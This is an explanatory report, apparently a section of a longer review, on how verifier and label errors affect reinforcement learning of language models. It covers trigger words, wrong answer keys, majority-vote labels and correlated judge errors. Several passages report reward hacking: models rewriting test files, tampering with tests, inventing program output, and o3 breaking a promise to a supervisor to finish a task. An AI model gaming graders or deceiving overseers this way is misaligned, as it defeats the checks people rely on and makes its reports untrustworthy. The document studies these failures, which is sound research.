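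In *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found broad support for this tolerance of random errors, with some exceptions. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, giving a J of 0.2, and their Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. But a Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

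In another exception, a Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained 21.4 points on the same test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether the Qwen model's gain came from a quirk of the training algorithm, prior exposure to the test questions or the model's existing ability. A higher test score after training is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was informative.

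### Errors that the model can trigger

A single value of J can't describe a verifier with systematic errors, because its false-positive rate depends on what the model writes. The grader from earlier that favours long answers accepts 40% of wrong long answers and no wrong short ones. If half of the wrong answers are long, J is 0.8. Once the model learns to pad every answer, J falls to 0.6, and correct answers still get more reward on average than wrong ones. But if the grader accepted every long answer, padding would reduce J to zero, and correct answers would get no more reward than wrong ones.

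Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of such errors using arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add errors to a correct verifier and still measure the model's true accuracy throughout training. They trained two models not yet trained to follow instructions, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new questions, with four answers per question.

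In some runs, the verifier made random errors. In others, it rejected correct answers because of their format, accepted wrong answers that were numerically close, or accepted any output containing a particular word. The researchers then tested the trained models on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each.

| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
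| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Randomly accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Randomly rejects 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
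| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues call the three outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives delayed learning. In the format case, the models first stopped using the rejected format and then learned the task almost as well as with a correct verifier. "Delay" understates the problem in OLMo's run with 50% random rejections, which was still 13.5 points short when training ended.

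Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its output. A model can therefore learn to avoid a systematic false negative, as long as the verifier still accepts some correct answers. If the verifier rejects every answer on a particular subject, the model learns nothing about that subject.

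When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then received a reward of 1, the advantages disappeared, and accuracy stopped rising. The gains over the starting scores make the improvement in arithmetic look larger than it was. Qwen already solved 53.3% of the sums before training when the researchers sampled its answers with less randomness, so a final accuracy of 64% to 69% is only a modest improvement.

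The two trigger words had very different effects because they led the models to answer in different ways. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary calculation. Models rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up its output because they could not run it. For the sum above, one invented output was −33.0534, while the correct answer is 79.637.

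### When does a trigger cause a plateau or a collapse?

Egashira and colleagues use a quantity called conditional advantage to measure whether a trigger accompanies good or bad answers. For a trigger $t$ that appears in $n$ outputs, it is the average

$$C_t=\frac{A^*_1+A^*_2+\dots+A^*_n}{n},$$

where $A^*_i$ is the advantage that the $i$-th of these outputs would have with a correct verifier. In the earlier group of eight answers, suppose that the two accepted answers are the correct ones. A phrase that appears in both of them and in two wrong ones has a conditional advantage of $(1.73+1.73-0.58-0.58)/4$, or about 0.58. A phrase that appears only in wrong answers has a value of −0.58.

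The researchers collected 9,216 outputs from the untrained OLMo model and found three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then ran 51 training runs, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular phrase. Accuracy depended on both the phrase's conditional advantage and how common it was at the start.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Behaviour |
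|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | Correct steps worded to include the phrase |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | Correct steps worded to include the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeats the instructions and never answers |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Correct answers without the phrase |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse, because training reinforced a habit that interfered with the task. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage mostly led to a plateau, even when they started out rare, because they spread along with correct answers. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared and did little harm.

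Those phrases die out even though the flawed verifier accepts every output that contains them. Egashira and colleagues explain that the reward for correct answers does not reinforce the phrases. The phrases probably die out because correct answers start out more common, so training amplifies those answers sooner, and as they spread, the phrases appear in fewer of the groups where they could earn a reward.

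A similar race may explain what happened when the researchers made the triggers unreliable. When "python" got an answer accepted only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but recovered after about step 100. At 50%, training was close to normal. A model that solves nine sums in ten earns more reward by calculating than by using a trigger that works half the time. Gupta and Joshi attribute the 50% result to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage depends only on the true rewards. It stays the same however often the trigger works, so it can't be the reason.

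Some triggers are hard for a model to exploit. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length was in a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Wide ranges were easier to hit, and ranges around 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models write in) harmed training most, probably because correctly trained models settle at about that length anyway.

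The effect of a verifier's errors also depends on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier that rewarded the word did it no harm. But the same model collapsed under most of the verifiers that accepted near misses, although these verifiers had only held back the untuned models. The general pattern also appeared in OLMo3-32B and across three random seeds, but all the experiments used one kind of arithmetic problem and errors that the researchers had designed.

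### Why a smaller error region can do more harm

Egashira and colleagues also tested a verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, either above or below. At the start of training, it made fewer mistakes than the symmetric verifier because it accepted only some of the wrong answers that the symmetric one did. Yet models trained with it were less accurate, especially OLMo.

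Suppose the true answer is 100 and the model's estimates fall between 95 and 105. A verifier that accepts everything from 90 to 110 accepts all of them, so the model gains no reward by moving its estimates away from 100. A verifier that accepts only 100 to 110 rejects about half of them. Raising every estimate by five would get them all accepted, but hardly any would then be exactly right. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided verifier caused this kind of systematic over- or underestimation.

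Developers therefore can't choose the safer of two verifiers by comparing their error rates on a fixed set of answers. They need to know which changes in the model's answers each verifier would reward. Conditional advantage helps with phrases that already occur, but calculating it requires correct verdicts on a sample of answers, and it can't reveal a trigger that the model hasn't discovered.

### Occasional use of a correct verifier

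A correct verifier may be too expensive to use at every step, so Egashira and colleagues tried alternating it with a flawed one. For errors that caused a plateau, using the correct verifier at one step in ten was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With the "python" error, the model still collapsed at that ratio, only a little more slowly, and preventing the collapse took a correct verifier at every second step.

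In most cases the model kept using the trigger and combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every output, so the model learned only from the steps that used the correct verifier. This makes the remedy less efficient than it first appears, and a model trained this way may still include the trigger in its answers.

### How far this holds for natural verifiers

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that the model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, and systematic errors tied to particular questions lower accuracy gradually or have little effect. They count wrong answer keys drawn from a model's own mistakes as errors of this last kind.

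Natural verifiers make all these kinds of error. Programs that match answers to mathematics problems err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Xu and colleagues raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% by repairing such false negatives during training. This fits the mild effect of false negatives in the arithmetic experiments. Model verifiers tend instead to accept wrong answers, and some do so because of features unrelated to correctness. Several training runs collapsed after the model being trained learned to produce such a feature.

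Even a checker that is a fixed program can have an error that the model learns to exploit. Helff and colleagues studied a logic task in which the model should find a rule that explains a set of labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether the predicted labels were right. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule. Reward and true accuracy began to diverge at about step 250. They did not diverge with a stricter checker that also required solutions to work on equivalent versions of the problem.

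The best evidence on the milder outcome comes from unit tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of rewarding a small coding model on the same 250 Python tasks. One version of the model trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about a hundred additional tests per task. Zhang trained each version for 400 steps with each of five random seeds.

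Roughly 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. Zhang examined 2,821 of these programs and found that about 48% were wrong, while the rest mostly failed because of defective tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on 292 other tasks, the model trained with the original tests was only 0.2 points less accurate, and the share of false positives did not grow during training.

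Most of the wrong programs that earned rewards were of kinds the model had already written before training, so training had preserved existing mistakes instead of teaching the model a way to fool the tests. Zhang compared 11 recurring errors with fresh samples from untrained models. For nine of the errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'.

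The arithmetic experiments suggest why the damage was so limited. The word "Certainly" worked on every sum, but a wrong program that passes the three tests for one task usually doesn't help with the next. A question-specific error can still misdirect learning. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training reinforced only programs that failed the additional tests.

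The result is less reassuring than a gap of 0.2 points suggests. Training improved both versions by only two or three points on the same kind of task, and by less on a second set, so there was little improvement for bad tests to undo. Zhang's upper bound on the gap, 0.75 points, is about a third of the average improvement. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. A more capable model or a longer run might find a weakness common to many tasks.

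The wider evidence has similar limits. In the synthesis, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi's rule is also easier to apply after training than before, because researchers often don't know that a model can trigger an error until it does.

### Does such training make models aim at the grader's wishes?

A model that writes "Certainly" may have learned only a rewarded habit. More worryingly, it may have learned a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. The habit is useless with a different verifier, but the strategy could help the model find new errors. A model with this strategy would resemble the human simulator described earlier, which reports what a person would believe instead of what is true.

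The two are hard to distinguish from a model's behaviour, because a model that aims to please the grader and one that aims to do the task act alike whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles and memos which stated that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. A second copy received documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference

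$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model uses feature $f$ (here, double quotation marks), $G$ is the grader's preference and $D$ that of the user or developer. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Opposing the two preferences is essential, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it and follow it for their sake.

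The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early stages to the late ones. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the fuller account of the experiments, includes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. An early version broke it 40% and 24%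 of the time, respectively.

These results show that the model came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader during training, but not that verifier errors were the cause. Two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, provide more direct evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks that they could pass by rewriting the test files, and both had learned to do so. On one coding-style feature, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

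Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals, which had not had the extra reinforcement learning, so some of the increase may come from reinforcement learning itself, as the o3 results suggest, rather than from the opportunity to cheat. Training a third copy on the same tasks with protected test files would separate the two effects. The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader.

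## Does the problem arise when another model writes the reference answers?

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model write the reference answers. A model can write an answer key before training begins, or label thousands of examples for a smaller and cheaper model. It can also supply labels for its own training. It answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct.

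Reference answers written by another model contain that model's mistakes. If the model in training tends to make the same mistakes, it can match the wrong reference answers without learning anything, and its reward will be high from the start. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model on its own wrong answers.

### Large gains from a wrong answer key

The earliest of these experiments seemed to show that wrong answers hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and varied only the reward. To make a wrong answer key, they took the untrained model's most common answer to each training question and kept only the questions where that answer was marked wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems.

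| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's commonest answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer from the key | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggested two ways a wrong answer key could help. Many wrong answers might be close to the right ones, so a model would need mostly correct reasoning to match them. The key might also work as a format check, because a response earns a reward only if it ends with an answer the program can read.

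They also found that almost any reward strengthened the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with the flawed rewards raised the share of solutions with code to about 90% or more. Llama and OLMo models had no useful habit of this kind, and the wrong key rarely helped them. But the habit can't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing "python", the wrong key still produced its full gain on MATH-500, though its gain on harder tests shrank.

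The gain from the coin toss is the disputed result from the previous section. Random rewards give an average advantage of zero, so they should push the model in no particular direction. But GRPO limits, or "clips", how far one update can change the probability of each token. Shao and colleagues calculate that this limit tilts random updates towards whatever the model already does often, and runs without clipping did not reliably reproduce the gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters, in Gupta and Joshi's summary, that the tilt is too small to matter and that strong models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards.

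*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this result to the choice of test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so it had probably seen many of them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues' results also support this explanation. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training cutoff, the flawed rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

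*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The prompt can therefore bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that such studies set their baselines too low, and that training should at least beat a better prompt. The objection is reasonable here, because when Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, its score rose by 15.0 points, over half the gain from training on the wrong key. In a revised version of the study, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in ability.

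### Checking the wrong answers

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 supposedly wrong answers from Shao and colleagues' key and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original reference listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format.

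They then screened the whole key. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program looked for matches, and GPT-5 judged the cases the program might have missed. The researchers inspected samples of 100 verdicts and revised the judge's instructions until they found no errors in a fresh sample. They found that 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were correct. The 40% in the first sample was probably bad luck, though at that rate a sample of 20 would contain so many correct answers only about one time in a hundred.

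With the 12,769 problems that remained, Zhu and Kang trained the same Qwen model again.

| Training labels | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's own wrong answers | 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (two American competitions) |
| The same, compared with rewarding format alone | About equal, or worse by 1.2 to 5.6 points |
| Random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |

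The model thus learns no more from a wrong key than from a rule that rewards any boxed answer. This supports Shao and colleagues' suggestion that the key works as a format check. Wrong labels also narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. When it had several attempts at each problem, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model.

Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid, because even with the screened key, the model did better than the untrained one when each had a single attempt. The correct answers hidden in the original key explain only part of the disagreement. On MATH-500, the model trained on the wrong key scored 5 points lower than the one trained on correct labels in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and 9 points lower in Zhu and Kang's. Zhu and Kang also trained on mixtures of right and wrong answers, and scores fell by an average of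 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%. If the drop grows about evenly in between, making 16.4% of the key correct would recover only about 1.5 points. Differences in training settings may account for the rest.

### Why a model's own mistakes are easy to match

During training, the model's average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with correct answers, mostly because Shao and colleagues used the untrained model's most common answer to each question as the label. The correct answers to those questions were therefore necessarily less common.

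Suppose the model answers a question 20 times. It gives the correct answer, 18, three times, the wrong answer 12 eight times, and nine other wrong answers once each. If the reference answer is 18, the average reward is 0.15. If the reference answer is 12, the average reward is 0.40 before any training. Each 12 then has an advantage of 1.22, and every other answer, including 18, has an advantage of −0.82. The model can raise its reward just by answering 12 more often. Finding a better method would not be rewarded, and training discourages the correct answers it already gives.

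Other measurements fit this account. The outputs of the model trained on wrong labels became less varied, and its AIME responses averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct labels. Its accuracy peaked at about step 200 and then declined, while the other model improved until about step 600. However, the 149% figure partly reflects the head start, so it measures how easy the labels were to match rather than how much the model learned to exploit them.

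A random number gives no such head start, because the model will hardly ever produce it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model can produce it and "inactive" if it can't. When a label is inactive, none of the model's answers earn a reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

It is therefore puzzling that random numbers did the most damage in Zhu and Kang's experiment, possibly because a model can occasionally match a number between 1 and 1,000 by chance. With 16 answers per question, a single accidental match has an advantage of 3.87, the largest possible, so training strongly reinforces the reasoning that produced it.

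Gupta and Joshi classify the model's own wrong answers as errors it cannot exploit, while Zhu and Kang say the model exploits them. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. No single trick, such as writing "Certainly", works on every question, which may be why accuracy declined gradually rather than collapsing. But the model does gain reward by being predictably wrong, so these errors are exploitable in the sense used here.

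Wrong labels do less harm when the correct answer is still the model's most common answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer, which the model may give less often than the correct one. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. A Llama model got worse when 50% or more were wrong. In mathematics, its training reward was nearly the same regardless of how many labels were wrong, so it was fitting the wrong answers about as easily as the correct ones. The Qwen result is compatible with Zhu and Kang's because a model can improve during training and still do worse than it would have with correct labels.

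### Human errors and attempted corrections

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, the text-to-SQL collection, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions. On a test set with corrected references, the models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

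People's mistakes do not come from the model's own habits, so the model starts out less likely to make the same ones. Human errors still did about as much damage as model-written errors, though the tasks and models differ too much for a close comparison. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models learned to reproduce the human errors or just learned less from questions whose labels they could not match.

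Zhu and Kang tried five modified training algorithms on mathematics problems with half the labels wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all the tests, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. One of the five, policy gradient with forward correction, adjusts the rewards for a known rate of errors, but it failed even though the researchers gave it the true rate. On the database questions, it again gave no consistent improvement and left models 5.1 to 16.3 points below clean training.

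Like loss correction, the method fails because it assumes that the verifier errs at random among correct answers and among incorrect ones. When a label is wrong, the verifier always rejects the correct answer and always accepts one particular wrong answer. An adjustment based on the overall error rate leaves that wrong answer with the highest reward.

Replacing suspect labels can work better. Yang and colleagues noticed that even when half the labels were wrong, the model's most common answers to the mislabelled questions became more accurate early in training, because what it learned from correctly labelled questions carried over. Their method, Online Label Refinement, replaces a label with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and makes up a growing share of the model's responses. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 3.6 points with inactive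 wrong labels and 3.9 points with active ones.

The theory behind Online Label Refinement assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label. Zhu and Kang's answer key breaks that assumption because its labels were the untrained model's most likely answers. On such questions, the method could easily confirm the wrong label.

### When the labelling model is a different one

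A wrong label from another model does the most harm if the model in training also tends to give that answer, which is more likely when the two models are related. Shao and colleagues found that models from one family usually responded alike to the same flawed rewards, and suggest that similar pretraining data gave them similar tendencies. In the neck scan example described earlier, two models that learned from some of the same labels also shared many errors.

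Neither result measures how much a model's relationship to its labeller affects what it learns. That would take an experiment that keeps the error rate fixed and varies only which model wrote the labels.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied the common case of a large model that labels data for a small one. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 2,818 short messages, each with a question and an answer, such as which department should handle a complaint. The same model then answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any message where the two answers differed. This removes one-off mistakes, but not a mistake the model makes both times. They then trained Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters, and tested it on 1,065 further messages from the same source.

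Laya's score of 86.9% measures its agreement with Qwen. If Laya had inherited one of Qwen's mistakes, the test would count it as correct. To estimate how many labels were doubtful, Khan and Misri had a model from another family answer the test questions, and its answers differed from Qwen's on 37 of them (3.5%). Laya's answer matched Qwen's on about 22 of the 37 and the other model's on about 12. Laya may have inherited errors from Qwen, or Qwen may have been right more often than the other model. Nobody established the correct answers, so we can't tell which.

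They also added errors to the training labels on purpose, while leaving the test labels alone.

| Labels replaced | Kind of replacement | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Another option at random | −0.2 |
| 20% | Another option at random | −3.4 |
| 40% | Another option at random | −8.7 |
| 20% | The option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 |

Confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones at the same error rate. All the wrong labels for a given option gave the same alternative, so they reinforced each other. These errors were class-conditional, so the experiment does not show what errors tied to particular wordings would do.

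The real disagreements between Qwen and the other model fell somewhere between random and confusable errors. By interpolation, a 3.5% error rate would lower Laya's score by about 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were confusable. These estimates are rough because each condition had only one training run, but they suggest that label errors were a minor problem for this classifier.

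A few bad examples can matter more when a student model copies a teacher's whole method. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, who trained six models on a teacher's worked solutions. In 1.2% of these, the teacher had cheated by tampering with the test. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Both were Qwen models, while a Llama model of similar size cheated little or not at all. Without the teacher's solutions, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance levelled off rather than collapsing. Removing solutions that failed the true test prevented the inherited cheating, but this requires a better test than the one the teacher fooled.

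Model-written labels can also be better than the human labels they replace, as GPT-5.5's were for the word-sense systems described earlier.

### Labels by majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the separate labeller with a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The model then trains on half of these answers, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label. It votes again at every step, so the labels change as the model does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% after it trained this way on the AIME 2024 questions without their answers.

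At the start of that run, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain the difference as a "lucky hit". If the correct answer is 18, the label is 12 and the model answers 7, the verifier rejects the 7, as it should, although it compared it with the wrong label. On a question with a wrong label, let $m$ be the share of the model's answers that match the label and $c$ the share that are correct. The verifier wrongly accepts the former and wrongly rejects the latter, so the share of correct rewards is

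$$1-m-c.$$

This is high when the model's wrong answers are scattered. Its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its answers at the start, so most wrong answers did not match the wrong label.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the rewards are a reliable basis for learning, but the share of correct rewards is a poor measure of this. The untrained model was right about 13% of the time, so a verifier that rejected every answer would teach the model nothing and still give the correct reward about 87% of the time, only five points below 92%.

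The count also doesn't reflect how much each reward affects training. If 17 of 100 answers to a question match a wrong label, 5 are correct and 78 are wrong in other ways, then 78% of the rewards are right. But the 17 accepted answers each have an advantage of 2.21 and the 83 rejected ones each have −0.45, so the positive and negative advantages balance exactly, and all of the positive advantage goes to one wrong answer. The verifier accepts none of the correct answers and 18% of the wrong ones, so J from the previous section is −0.18 for this question. Training on this question alone would eliminate the correct answer.

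The method therefore probably works because some questions have correct labels and learning carries over from one question to another. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found such transfer with a related reward, which favours answers the model is confident about. They trained a model separately on six problems where the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, but its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

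The accuracy of the initial vote did not limit the result either. On AMC, a smaller Qwen model ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority votes. Some of the gains may also arise because Qwen models tend to improve with almost any reward. Shao and colleagues found that majority-vote training often failed with other model families, although Zuo and colleagues report a gain of 15.1 points on MATH-500 for a Llama model.

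### Why longer runs collapse

Majority-vote training makes a model more certain of the answer it already prefers. He and colleagues calculate how far one round of updates could go. If $p$ is the probability of the commonest answer, its probability after training to the optimum for the current vote is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three rounds. Real updates go only part of the way, but in the same direction. Correctness does not appear in the formula, so a popular wrong answer spreads as fast as a popular right one.

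This sharpening alone would not make accuracy collapse. If the most common answer to each question never changed, the model would end up giving it every time, and accuracy would settle at the share of questions on which the initial vote was right. Accuracy can fall below that level only if the votes become less accurate. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the majority labels declined steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. When the researchers excluded the wrong labels from training, performance remained stable.

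He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 problems. At first it did at least as well as when trained with correct answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They varied the main training settings, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In another run that Gupta and Joshi describe, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose. This can happen because a model that gives the same wrong answer to a question every time gets the full reward.

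Zuo and colleagues' successful runs used small test sets, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024. He and colleagues agree that small sets are safer, because training on them changes the model less broadly. Average accuracy can still fail to reveal damage. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

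*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority vote. Either the sample misses the model's most likely answer, or that answer is itself wrong. Collecting more votes fixes only the first problem. Another option is to discard doubtful answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that very common answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong, so most false rewards came from answers of middling frequency. But discarding doubtful answers would not catch a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

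Information from outside the model can overturn a popular mistake. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an external tool checks the answers before the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that giving extra weight to answers that passed the check beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, even though only 25% to 39% of those answers were right. Discarding the answers that failed made results worse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, correct labels for 20% of the problems also prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random.

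## Does the problem arise when another model grades the answers?

Developers also use language models as judges to score benchmarks, filter training data and supply rewards, because a model judge costs far less than a person. The judge's verdict is then the reference label. A model gains from the judge's errors if the judge tends to accept its wrong answers. One reason a judge may accept a wrong answer is that it would have given the same answer itself.

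### How often do models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used models' answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

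On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random choice would produce 12.7% agreement, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

A regression shows which pairs agree most. The last row below adds up the separate and joint effects of the two models' accuracies.

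| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, the overlap between two models' errors depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they had the same developer, so if both models are accurate, choosing a judge from another company removes little of the overlap. Some pairs overlap for no obvious reason. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

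Some wrong options would tempt anyone, so models should agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Models may also favour certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that a letter preference was the largest shared pattern in 24 models' errors beyond overall skill, but the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preferences therefore probably explain little of the agreement among stronger models.

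### Shared mistakes or a wrong answer key?

If the answer key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have wrong keys, and that two strong models both answer 27 of those correctly. On the other 970 questions, both models are wrong 50 times, and by chance they choose the same one of the three wrong options about 17 times. They therefore seem to share 44 of 77 mistakes, or 57%, although they have no tendency to make the same mistakes.

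Two weaker models might both be right on 15 of the questions with wrong keys and both be wrong on 300 others, giving the same wrong answer on 100 of those. They would then seem to make the same mistake on 115 of 315 questions, or 37%. Wrong keys can therefore make errors look more correlated as models improve, which is the trend that Kim and colleagues report.

Wrong keys are unlikely to account for all of the 60% average agreement on HELM. To raise agreement from one third to 60%, 40% of the questions that both models in a pair are marked wrong on would need to have wrong keys. The Google and Writer models were both marked wrong on about 22% of the questions, so for such a pair, nearly 9% of the whole test would need wrong keys, which would be a high rate. Wrong keys could explain more of the agreement between the strongest models, which miss fewer questions.

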